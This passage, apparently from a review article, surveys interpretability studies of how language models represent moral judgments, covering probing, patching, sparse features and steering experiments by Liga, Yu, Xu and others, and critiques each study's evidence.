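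Results were less encouraging when Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions from 30 short vignettes that psychologists had written and validated, using the difference between average hidden states instead of trained probes. In OLMo-2 7B, the two versions of each foundation's direction had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while different foundations within the original dataset averaged 0.41 by the same method. So a foundation's direction depended at least as much on the texts used to compute it as on the foundation itself. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate, which would lower the agreement, and the cosines are still above the near-zero values expected for unrelated directions.

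The arrangement of the directions did not match Moral Foundations Theory, which supplied the labels. The theory groups care, fairness and liberty as protecting individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding groups together. In OLMo-2 1B, care fell in the same cluster as sanctity at 10 of the 16 layers. This is weak evidence against the theory's grouping. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so the statistical test could not have reached the usual significance threshold whatever the data.

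Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma in which two foundations conflict. The two relevant foundation directions accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson interprets much of the remainder as a representation of moral conflict itself, but acknowledges that differences in writing style probably contribute. Style seems the safer explanation, because the dilemmas were short narratives and the other sentences were plain statements.

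### Five ethical theories

A richer set of labels might show whether models distinguish between ways of reasoning about morality as well as between moral topics. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) used ETHICS, a benchmark with parts on deontology (duties and rules), utilitarianism (consequences), virtue, justice and commonsense morality. The study probed six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

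Probe accuracy in Llama reached 95% for virtue but only 84% for utilitarianism. Xu and colleagues suggest that models encode character traits more readily than evaluations of outcomes, but the tasks also differ in ways that have little to do with ethical theory. For virtue items, the model must judge whether a behaviour reflects a given trait, which it can often do by associating "generous" with giving money away. For utilitarian items, it must judge which of two scenarios is preferable, and the benchmark's answer is the more pleasant one.

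Xu and colleagues next trained a probe on each part of ETHICS, using the layer 65% of the way through each model, and tested it on the other parts. A deontology probe scored 67% on virtue, while a commonsense probe scored 51% on justice, which is about chance. They take this unevenness as strong evidence against a single good-or-bad direction, because such a direction should transfer equally well to every part.

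That argument assumes that the labels in every part of ETHICS mean something like "good" and "bad", which they don't. If a virtue item pairs a man who runs from danger with the trait "cowardly", the correct answer is yes, even though cowardice is bad. Transfer to such items would therefore be poor even in a model with only a good-or-bad direction. Differences in question format could also explain part of the pattern. Xu and colleagues argue that reliance on surface cues would make transfer uniform, but two templates can share cues that a third lacks, as happened with Shi's four sources.

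The probes were often confident when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues measured the gap between the probability a probe assigned to its answers and the share it got right, and in some transfers this gap exceeded 0.4. They infer that the different theories share features inside the model. The gap could have a simpler explanation. A linear probe's confidence depends only on how far a hidden state is from its dividing line, and the hidden state for an unfamiliar kind of question can easily be far from the line on the wrong side. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap describes the probes and doesn't directly measure the model's own uncertainty.

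They also tried to connect the probes with the models' answers. For each scenario they took the probability p_d from the deontology probe and p_u from the utilitarianism probe, and computed

conflict = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

where c = 2|p − 0.5| is a probe's confidence. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.1, the conflict score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they give 0.9 and 0.5, the score is 0, because the second probe has no opinion. The team then had each of three models answer each scenario ten times. Answers varied more where the conflict was higher, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation. Harder scenarios could produce both the conflict and the wavering answers, and the analysis did not control for difficulty.

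After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran further checks, which they reported in its limitations section. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions before and after rewording had a low correlation, so the probes were relying partly on features of the ETHICS templates. The team also tried steering the model by adding a probe's direction to its hidden states while it ran. This changed whether the model preferred option A or option B but did not make its answers more accurate.

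Xu and colleagues maintain that the uneven transfer and the growth of accuracy across layers still accurately describe their results. That is fair, since probes trained on one part of ETHICS do fail on some other parts, in models of several sizes from several developers. But the rewording result makes it much harder to conclude from these failures that the models represent ethical theories separately, because the failures may instead come from differences in how the questions are written.

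*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) probed models while they reasoned instead of using fixed question templates. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each written step and divided 100 points among five ethical theories. Probes on hidden states came 17% to 22% closer to these scores than a baseline built from the typical scores at each step. This gain is modest, and the probes may be partly detecting vocabulary, since a step that mentions duties will usually contain words about duties. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B but 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B, so the study did not find a common location for ethical theories in models of this size.

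### Moral probes across languages

Testing a probe in a second language keeps it from relying on spelling, since English spellings don't help with Chinese sentences. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 models in *The Straight and Narrow*. Their sentences come in pairs with the same neutral opening, one with a virtuous ending and the other with a vicious one. For example, after "At the animal shelter", the narrator either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the sentences around keywords from an English moral dictionary and a separately compiled Chinese one.

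A probe that classified text into ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each of five moral foundations, was 65.6% accurate at its best layer, compared with 10% for guessing. This is harder than telling moral from neutral text because every wrong option is also a moral category.

To compare the languages, Hu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each category in each language and tested it in the other. They then took the English probe's accuracy on Chinese and subtracted the Chinese probe's accuracy on English.

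| Category | English to Chinese, minus Chinese to English |
|---|---|
| care | about −0.28 |
| betrayal (vice of loyalty) | about −0.29 |
| authority, virtue | about +0.22 |
| sanctity, virtue | about +0.30 |

The Chinese care probe worked much better on English than the English one did on Chinese, and the reverse held for sanctity. Only the probes for degradation, the vice opposed to sanctity, transferred well in both directions. Those for cheating, loyalty and subversion transferred poorly both ways.

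Hu and colleagues attribute the gaps to culture, arguing that the Chinese representation of care reflects the Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence, which is broader than avoiding harm. They may be right, but the two dictionaries contain different words, and the Chinese one includes concepts such as filial piety that its compilers chose for their cultural importance. Sentences with a wider vocabulary could produce a more general probe even if the model represents morality the same way in both languages.

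The successful transfers are decent evidence that some moral information in these models does not depend on the language. However, the probes could still be relying on keywords. A multilingual model may well give the Chinese word for "filthy" a hidden state similar to that of its English counterpart, so a probe that had learned to detect "filthy" would work in both languages.

### Comparisons with human brains

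Human data can also help check whether a model's moral distinctions resemble people's. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) measured the similarity between models' hidden states and fMRI recordings of people making moral judgments. According to its introduction, this was the first such measurement for moral reasoning. Training the models on some of the recordings did not make their hidden states more similar to the rest.

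The preprint *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* reports closer agreement between models and the brain. It uses representational similarity analysis, which can compare neurons with hidden states even though they have no common units. The researcher makes one table of how similar each pair of moral items is inside the model and another of how similar the brain's responses to them are, then compares the tables. In several mid-sized models, the best match was between the middle layers and the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. The same layers also predicted how wrong people judged the acts to be. The region is a plausible match because, according to UC Santa Barbara, it was among those that separated moral from non-moral judgment in an fMRI study of 64 people.

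The preprint also found a hierarchy among the foundations that is consistent with Moral Foundations Theory. Reblitz-Richardson did not find this hierarchy in the OLMo models, but the two studies used different models and materials, and the OLMo test was too weak to be conclusive.

A brain and a language model can produce matching similarity tables through quite different processes. Two stories about betrayal may be alike in topic and in how upsetting they are, and both the brain and the model could group them because of those similarities. Predicting wrongness ratings is more relevant evidence that a model represents moral distinctions, though a measure of valence would also predict such ratings fairly well.

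### Eliciting moral judgments without labels

All the probes so far learned from labels that people or other models supplied, so the labels might have put the moral distinction there. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested whether pretrained models could produce the labels themselves. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, works from the probabilities the model assigns to possible labels, and does not read hidden states. It starts with a few moral claims labelled true or false at random, and then repeatedly does the following:

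1. Propose a label for a new claim, or a different label for an old one.
2. Remove contradictions, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A".
3. Score the whole set by how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled claims.
4. Keep the change if the score rises, and occasionally keep it even if the score falls, so that the search does not get stuck.

The team tried this on four open-weight models with no chat training. On a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of human judgments about everyday conduct, the labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time in every model. The chat versions of the same models agreed with people less often when asked directly. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral 7B. Accuracy improved least on the utilitarianism part, from 52% to 60% in Llama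 3.1 8B, and Xu and colleagues' probes also did worst on that part.

This is good evidence that people's moral judgments form a pattern in what these models learned from text, before any developer trained them to behave well. However, the method finds the most consistent labelling, which need not reflect a grasp of wrongness. Labelling claims by what most people would approve of would also score well. The datasets are also public, so some of their items may have been in the models' training text.

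### Decodable but unused

A successful probe shows that a model's hidden states contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a case where a model apparently did not use it. They took 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each, and gave these to the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B.

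A probe on the hidden states distinguished sympathetic from condemning versions of a story with 92% accuracy in the pretrained model and 97% in the instruction-tuned one. The researchers also asked each model about the act and measured the difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No", the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Moving from the condemning to the sympathetic version raised this difference by 12.18 points in the instruction-tuned model and by 0.04 in the pretrained one. The pretrained model's hidden states therefore encoded how the story was told, but this had no detectable effect on its answer.

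Pretrained models are not very good at answering questions, so the null result may have occurred partly because this one did not treat the prompt as a question. Even then, the probe would have read information that the model's answer did not reflect.

A model could use a moral distinction in its verdicts without using it in inference. Even if a probe could read "obligatory" off a model's hidden states perfectly, in new wording and in several languages, the model might still deny that the obligatory act is permissible. To test this, a researcher would have to check whether the model accepts "you may" and rejects "you need not" when the probe classifies its hidden states as "obligatory". None of the probing studies described here ran that check.

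## Changing a model's internal states to see what drives its moral verdicts

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain a moral distinction, but Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a model whose answers apparently did not depend on such a distinction. To find out what a verdict depends on, researchers change something inside the model while it runs and see whether the verdict changes. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) did this with unusually good controls in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They tested 14 open-weight models, which were the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 2024 with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

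### Patching, removal, sparse features and steering

Most of the interventions target attention heads, the units within a layer that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the models, has 512 heads.

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on the prompt "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and saves the output of one attention head. The researcher then runs it on the same prompt with "Mocking" in place of "Comforting", but replaces that head's output with the saved one. If this makes the model more likely to answer "good", the head's output affects the verdict. Repeating this for every head shows which ones affect it most.

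Removal, or ablation, replaces a component's output with its average across prompts, which erases anything specific to the current prompt. It measures how much the model depends on a head, whereas patching shows that the head can change a verdict.

Sparse autoencoders break a hidden state into parts that are easier to interpret. An autoencoder of this kind is a small network that learns to approximate a hidden state h as

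h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction that the network learns from data, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. One autoencoder that Liga and colleagues trained for Llama-3.2-1B has 16,384 features and uses 64 at a time. Because so few are active at once, researchers can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it. The sum is only an approximation, though, and anything it misses does not show up in the features.

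Steering adds a direction v to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A larger α gives a stronger push, and a negative α reverses it. Any large enough push will change a model's answers, so a steering result means little without a comparison. In Llama-3.2-1B, a direction for moral approval moved the answers about four times as far as 20 random directions did on average, but 3 of the 20 moved them at least half as far as the moral direction did.

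### Three readings of a "moral" component

Suppose that patching an attention head changes how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". The head could be responding to the prompt's moral content, to the need to judge someone's conduct (which a prompt about rudeness or recklessness would also involve), or just to the word "morally". Most earlier studies compared moral prompts with immoral or neutral ones, which cannot separate these explanations. The table shows where each explanation predicts that the head will have a large effect.

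| The head responds to | Prompt ending in "is morally" | Prompt ending in "is" |
|---|---|---|
| moral content | moral cases only | moral cases only |
| any normative judgment | moral cases and cases about other norms | moral cases and cases about other norms |
| the cue word | every case, moral or not | no case |

To test these predictions, Liga and colleagues wrote minimal pairs of short phrases, with one phrase in each pair better than the other. Their final set had 227 pairs.

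| Kind of pair | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| moral | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child |
| prudence | 37 | inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| etiquette | 22 | greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| aesthetics | 24 | trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| evidence | 24 | verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| descriptive | 40 | a harvest after steady rain / after severe drought |

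Five annotators rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing each pair's category, and the researchers dropped the 15 that did not clearly fit. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how far the difference within a pair was a moral matter, the remaining moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. So people see the two groups as different, and the pairs are a fair test of whether a model treats them differently.

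The researchers showed the models each pair with and without "morally" at the end. They put two sentences before each phrase, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, because models would otherwise seldom continue with an evaluative word. They scored each version by adding up the model's probabilities for 14 favourable next words, such as "acceptable", "right" and "good", and subtracting its probabilities for 14 unfavourable ones, such as "unacceptable", "wrong" and "bad". The gap is the better version's score minus the worse version's. For example, if comforting the child scored 0.40 and mocking it scored −0.30, the gap would be 0.70.

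### The heads behind the verdict

Liga and colleagues had already searched for the important heads using 73 older moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones. In the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs. As with Shi's probe, this difference came from the wording of the prompts rather than their content. The descriptive prompts ended in phrases such as "is typically" and had their own lists of answer words, and almost every head had a smaller effect on them. Across all heads, effects on the moral pairs were 2.25 times as large as on those descriptive pairs, but only 1.03 times as large as on 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally".

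To correct for this, the researchers compared how each pair's total effect divides among the heads:

share of head h on pair i = |effect of h on i| ÷ sum of |effects| of all heads on i

If a model had three heads with effects of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, their shares would be 60%, 30% and 10%, and doubling all the effects would not change the shares. In each model they kept the ten heads, called the located heads, that had most favoured moral pairs in the original search. They then measured the located heads' combined share on the 227 new pairs, which had not been used to choose the heads.

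The original search looked for heads that favoured morality, but the ten it found were no more involved in judging cruelty than in judging bad manners or careless camping. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the heads' share of the effect on moral pairs to their share on pairs about other norms averaged 1.00 across the 14 models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads carried slightly less of the effect on moral pairs. Both averages fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful difference. In single models the ratio ranged from 0.70 to 1.22.

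These heads also aren't just responding to the cue word "morally". Without it in the prompt, they still carried four to five times the share carried by ten randomly chosen heads.

The search could have picked the wrong heads, so the researchers chose ten new ones on a random half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With the cue, the ratio was 1.04. Heads chosen in the same way on the pairs about other norms favoured those pairs by a ratio of 1.01. Both sets of heads were therefore about equally unspecialised.

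Removing the located heads shows how much the models need them. The table gives the median reduction in the gap across the 14 models.

| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms |
|---|---|---|
| two example sentences, then "… is morally" | 23% | 28% |
| two example sentences, then "… is" | 18% | 21% |
| "… is" and nothing else | 24% | 22% |
| a question asking whether the phrase is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
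| "… is socially" | 37% | 35% |
| a choice between option A and option B | 24% | 21% |

Only the first two rows use the score described above, so loss sizes are not strictly comparable between rows. In every row, though, the loss is similar for moral pairs and for other norms.

The results are weakest for the choice between two options. Removing the located heads did more damage than removing any of the 20 random sets of heads in only six of the models for moral pairs and seven for the other pairs, and in two instruction-tuned models the gap grew. This prompt contains no evaluative words, so the heads may partly produce words such as "good" and "wrong", as well as working out which option is better.

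The heads also matter for text that the researchers did not write. The researchers tested them on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, such as training a dog to shake hands (acceptable) and smothering a crying baby (unacceptable). Removing the located heads reduced the difference between the acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. Most of the difference remained, so other parts of these models also contribute to moral verdicts.

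### Good and bad without right and wrong

The results so far favour the reading that the heads respond to any normative judgment. If they responded only to that, they should matter less when nobody's conduct is being judged. At first they seemed to, since their share was about a fifth larger on pairs about non-moral norms than on descriptive pairs. But all 40 descriptive pairs were about things, such as harvests, while the normative pairs described people doing something, so the difference may not come from normative judgment.

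Liga and colleagues therefore wrote more descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a village raffle. They kept the 58 that three language models sorted as intended. Without "morally" in the prompt, the located heads carried the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence (ratio 1.00, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.09). With "morally", their share was about halfway between their share on those four kinds of pairs and their share on the pairs about things. So without that word, the heads' share did not distinguish judgments of what someone did from judgments of what happened to them.

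This suggests that the heads serve evaluation in general, since losing a raffle is bad but not morally wrong. MoralDirection's axis may also have tracked valence, but here there is direct evidence that much of the mechanism that produces moral verdicts also produces verdicts on good and bad luck.

However, the scoring may exaggerate the similarity, because the list of unfavourable words includes both "wrong" and "bad". A model that completed "Losing the raffle is" with "bad" and "Mocking a crying child is" with "wrong" would be using both words correctly, but the score would treat the two answers as the same. A better way to look for anything specific to wrongness would be to score the two words separately and then patch to find which heads shift a model from one to the other. A model could also use the words correctly while relying on the same machinery for moral and non-moral evaluations.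 Some psychologists, including Jonathan Haidt, think that people make moral judgments with a general capacity for evaluation, while Elliot Turiel argued that morality is a domain of its own.

### Features that respond to the word "morally"

The sparse features gave a different result from the heads. In each of 14 autoencoders covering seven of the models, Liga and colleagues found between 37 and 222 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. But the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and most of the neutral ones in "is typically", so the features may have been responding to these endings. To check, the team swapped the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average response of 91 of the features.

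| Content of the prompt | Ending | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| neutral | "typically" | 0.001 |
| neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

Changing one word nearly deactivated the features on moral content and activated them on neutral content. On the new pairs, descriptive phrases that ended in "is morally" activated the features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. For example, the features responded to a prompt about a harvest after steady rain when it was followed by "is morally". They responded about four fifths as strongly to "ethically" at the end of the prompt, half as strongly to "socially", and hardly at all when "Morally speaking" came at the beginning. The features mostly detect a moral word at the position where the researchers measured them.

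Some other features did distinguish moral pairs from pairs about other norms. To test whether this distinction was special, the researchers compared it with splits among the other norms, such as prudence and etiquette against aesthetics and evidence. When the prompt included "morally", 12 of the 14 autoencoders had more features that separated moral pairs from the rest than features that made any of these other splits. Without the word, only three did. Part of the reason may be that "morally" suits the moral pairs best. Using "socially", which suits etiquette, made the etiquette pairs stand out in five autoencoders.

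A lack of moral features in this study is weak evidence that the models themselves lack them. The autoencoders reproduced most hidden states fairly well but captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, which is what matters for a verdict.

### What the models know about the kind of norm

Although the located heads treat all the norms alike, the models can tell the norms apart. Liga and colleagues gave each model five examples, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". The most probable standard matched the annotators' choice for 81% to 92% of the prompts, depending on the model, where guessing would give 20%.

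Information about the standard is present even when the prompt does not ask for it, and in heads where it seems to do little. A classifier identified the standard from the output of the located heads 83% of the time, and it did equally well with ten random heads. This is another case in which a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of what a component contributes.

To test whether the information affects verdicts, the researchers looked for the direction associated with moral words such as "morality" and "ethics" in the eight smallest models. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates from a middle layer which word the model is likely to produce. They then removed this direction or replaced it with the direction of another norm. In seven of the eight models, this reduced the gap on moral pairs by 2% to 11% and affected the other pairs less or not at all. So the information that a case is moral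 does strengthen the verdict, but only slightly.

Similarly, removing the neurons that best separated moral pairs from the others reduced the moral gap by 5% to 9% in four Llama models and left the other gaps nearly unchanged. Topic could still explain this, since moral pairs often mention children, strangers or theft. Liga and colleagues checked with 23 sets of "twins", which describe the same scenario in nearly the same words. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt harms someone else, while driving off without fastening your own harms only the driver. Removing the neurons weakened both verdicts by about the same amount, apart from a difference of one or two percentage points in the two 8B Llama models. The neurons therefore seem to respond to the situation rather than to whether it is a moral matter.

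The models did distinguish the twins. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", moral words were more probable for the moral version in 84% of the twins. For example, they were more probable for the child's seatbelt than for the driver's own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin 90% of the time. The verdicts reflected the difference less consistently. The gap was clearly larger for the moral twin in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and never clearly smaller. Since the twins share almost all their vocabulary, this is some of the best evidence that these models represent more than the topic of a moral case, though any competent speaker should notice whose safety is at stake.

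Steering experiments support the idea of a common evaluative core. The researchers computed a direction by averaging the difference between the hidden states of acceptable and unacceptable versions, using only half of the pairs about non-moral norms. Adding this direction while the models judged other pairs made every kind of verdict more favourable, including moral and descriptive ones, in all 14 models. The shift was 40% to 240% of the normal gap. A direction computed from moral pairs was very similar (cosine 0.72 to 0.94).

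Liga and colleagues used the same sentence format for every kind of case, so this agreement makes it more likely that differences in question format caused the failed transfers between parts of ETHICS in Xu and colleagues' study.

Another direction runs from the average hidden state for other norms to the average for moral cases. Adding it made the models more likely to call a case moral when asked what kind of matter it was. But in prompts that asked only for a verdict, it made the verdicts on all kinds of pairs less favourable. The direction affects how a model classifies a case but does not seem to control a separate kind of moral disapproval.

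These results come from short English phrases that all the models received as plain text to complete. The instruction-tuned models were trained with a chat format that the experiments did not use, so the results do not show how these models reach a verdict in conversation. All the models are also much smaller than the best current ones.

### Moral foundations and social norms

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They argue that these models contain structured representations of the moral foundations and do not merely imitate moral language.

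They started from a published set of 130 one-sentence scenarios, such as one about a girl who laughs at a student for forgetting her lines in a school play. With GPT-5-mini they expanded this to about 200 for each of the five foundations and for a sixth category, social norms, which covers breaches of convention. An invented example of the sixth category is a man who wears pyjamas to the bank. For each foundation and layer they computed

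v = (average hidden state for the foundation) − (average hidden state for social norms)

Subtracting the average for social-norm violations, such as wearing pyjamas to the bank, should cancel whatever they share with moral violations such as cruelty, including the fact that someone is misbehaving. That makes them a better control than neutral sentences. Sentiment does not obviously explain the result, since the loyalty scenarios were more positive than the social-norm ones on an automatic measure, while the authority scenarios were more negative.

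The researchers then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled with moral foundations, scoring each post by the dot product of its hidden state with v. In all 35 pairs of pretrained model and foundation, posts about the foundation tended to score higher than the comparison posts. These models had not been instruction-tuned, so the separation must come from ordinary text prediction.

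The separation is modest, however. In the best pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, a random post with the label scored higher than a random comparison post 66% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from a useless vector. For a typical model, the figure was 61% for authority and 56% for loyalty. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers reported results from the layer that best separated the same posts. In the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers.

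It is also unclear what the comparison posts were, because Yu and colleagues call them social-norm posts in some places and non-moral posts in others. If they had no moral content, the Reddit test compares moral talk with ordinary talk, and a vector that only detected moral vocabulary would pass it. The test of whether the vectors work on natural text would then lack the control that makes the vectors interesting.

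The vectors for loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. The fairness vector was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and the sanctity vector was separate from the others in 12. Only the closeness of loyalty and authority fits Moral Foundations Theory. Reblitz-Richardson's OLMo probes did not match the theory's grouping either.

### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

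Yu and colleagues next added the vectors to the models' hidden states while the models answered a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They scored each answer as the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each rating. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a foundation's vector raised its score in a nearly straight line, and subtracting the vector lowered it. At the steering strengths they used, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so the steering was not simply breaking the models.

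The result of 68 out of 70 is less decisive than it looks. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the strongest positive response among those that met their criteria. Small changes to a smooth function usually have nearly linear effects, whatever their direction, so some layer would probably respond this way to many random vectors too. Comparing the moral vectors with random ones would show how much of the response is specific to the moral vectors.

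The scores also cover only the matching foundation, so they don't show whether the care vector raised the ratings for fairness and loyalty as well. If it did, it might simply make a model agree more with questionnaire statements.

Yu and colleagues did test for effects outside the questionnaire. They steered 14 models along the difference between care and authority, then measured their answers to a separate questionnaire about personal values. Psychologists would expect a push towards care to raise concern for others' welfare and lower attachment to tradition and conformity. The changes matched expectations in 76% of 84 cases (six outcomes per model), compared with 50% by chance. This is decent evidence that the steering direction represents something at least somewhat more general than answers to one questionnaire, though two of the six outcomes are composites that overlap with the others.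 Results differed greatly between models. Four matched all seven predictions, counting one about political ideology, while the pretrained Mistral-7B matched none.

They also steered with the ten sparse features that best matched each vector, which had a stronger effect than the vector itself in 17 of 20 cases. But what activates these features suggests that a feature can influence moral answers without representing a moral concept. GPT-5.1 labelled the features, and human reviewers checked the labels. Some of the care features respond to descriptions of severe suffering, but another responds to advice about avoiding tooth decay. The authority features include one for polite, expert-style answers and one for mentions of assistants, such as "assistant professor". One of the fairness features tracks the quality of evidence in medical studies.

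### Whether the two studies conflict

Liga and colleagues found no separate moral mechanism, which seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding of separate directions for five kinds of moral concern. Differences between models cannot fully explain this, because both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, in pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

The two teams mostly measured different things. Yu and colleagues asked whether hidden states for moral scenarios differ from those for breaches of convention. Liga and colleagues asked which components produce a favourable or unfavourable verdict, and whether those components have a larger effect in moral cases. A model could easily represent one case as being about cruelty and another as being about manners, and then use the same attention heads to condemn both. Liga and colleagues regard the two studies as compatible,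 and their results are consistent with this explanation, since their models usually named the right standard.

Studies disagree about how much the moral information matters. Yu and colleagues conclude that their vectors control moral behaviour, while Liga and colleagues found that removing information about the standard weakens moral verdicts by only a few per cent. Steering, which adds a direction, can push a model further along that direction than an ordinary prompt would, and so produce large effects from something that normally matters little. Removing a direction is therefore better evidence about how a model usually reaches its verdicts.

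The outcomes measured were different too. A model could agree more strongly that compassion is important without judging a cruel act more harshly. Steering with the care vector while a model judges Liga and colleagues' pairs would allow a direct comparison. If the vector changed verdicts on mocking a child much more than verdicts on avoiding a host, that would be good evidence of a distinctively moral influence. Until someone tries this, the most plausible view is that models of this size represent which kind of norm is at issue but use largely the same mechanism to condemn breaches of every kind.

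### Etiquette, endorsement and ethical theories

Evidence from etiquette supports the same conclusion. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, trained a probe to separate right from wrong in everyday moral scenarios from ETHICS. They then applied the probe's direction to stories about customs in 75 countries. The models had to say whether the behaviour in each story was socially acceptable, without being told the country. In one story, Emily gives a friend flowers with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon.

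The chat version of Llama-2 13B tended to reject acceptable customs more when a story's hidden state lay further towards "wrong" on the moral direction (a correlation of 0.55 in absolute value). Most of the 12 models showed a similar pattern, although the Gemma models mostly did not. Steering Llama-2 towards "right" made it reject fewer acceptable customs but also accept more unacceptable ones. A direction learned from moral cases therefore affected judgments about customs such as gifts and greetings, much as Liga and colleagues' direction from non-moral norms affected moral judgments.

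*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, presented at ICML in 2026, extends the idea of a shared core to ethical theories. It tested 13 open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on six moral systems, including deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The researchers asked whether each system has its own region of the hidden states or whether all of them reduce to one axis of approval, and they found something in between. A small subspace of the hidden state, consisting of a few directions and their combinations, drives the models' moral answers. The researchers call it an endorsement subspace. Each system has its own direction within it, but one system's direction can largely substitute for another's, and some substitutions work better than others.

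The finding suggests that a probe can distinguish two theories even when the model's verdicts hardly depend on the distinction. The researchers could already recover the subspace in pretrained models. Further training on example answers reshaped it more than the later training on people's preferences did. Since all six systems are moral ones, the result does not show whether the subspace is specific to morality. Liga and colleagues' results suggest that models may also use much of it when they endorse a prudent act or a well-kept garden hedge.

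*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, ACL 2026) examined three chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters and reported layers where the same attention heads were useful for both deontology and utilitarianism, but the neurons that came next differed. Blocking the signal from the shared heads to the neurons for one theory should then favour the other. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the preference for utilitarianism, measured as a share of the two theories, rose from 62% to 84% when the signal to the deontological neurons was blocked, and fell to 20% when the signal to the utilitarian neurons was blocked. In Vicuna-7B, however, blocking the signal to the deontological neurons lowered the preference for utilitarianism from 81% to 61%.

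The researchers measured the effect mainly by having the model continue the words "From a" and comparing the probability of the first token of "utilitarianism" with that of "deontology". They also chose the neurons by how strongly each one promotes those tokens. Blocking neurons that promote the word "deontology" would make that word less likely even if the model still weighed duties and consequences in the same way. A human evaluation also supported the method, but the main results are better evidence that the intervention changes which theory a model names than that it changes how the model reasons.

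## Whether moral verdicts survive paraphrase and retelling

The experiments on hidden states need open-weight models, and most of these experiments use short, fixed phrases. A simpler test, which works on any model, is to reword a case such as Maya's and check whether the model's verdict stays the same. Xu and colleagues' probes did badly on a test of this kind, but that result concerned the probes' predictions, not the models' own answers.

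### How researchers measure stability

A typical study has a language model reword a set of moral questions, asks the models being tested every version, and counts how often their verdicts change.

Machine paraphrasing can easily alter the case, so the paraphrases need checking. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) kept only those that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, an automatic measure that gives higher scores to paraphrases that keep the meaning and use different words. Different wording matters because a model that relies on vocabulary can easily handle a paraphrase that repeats most of the original words.

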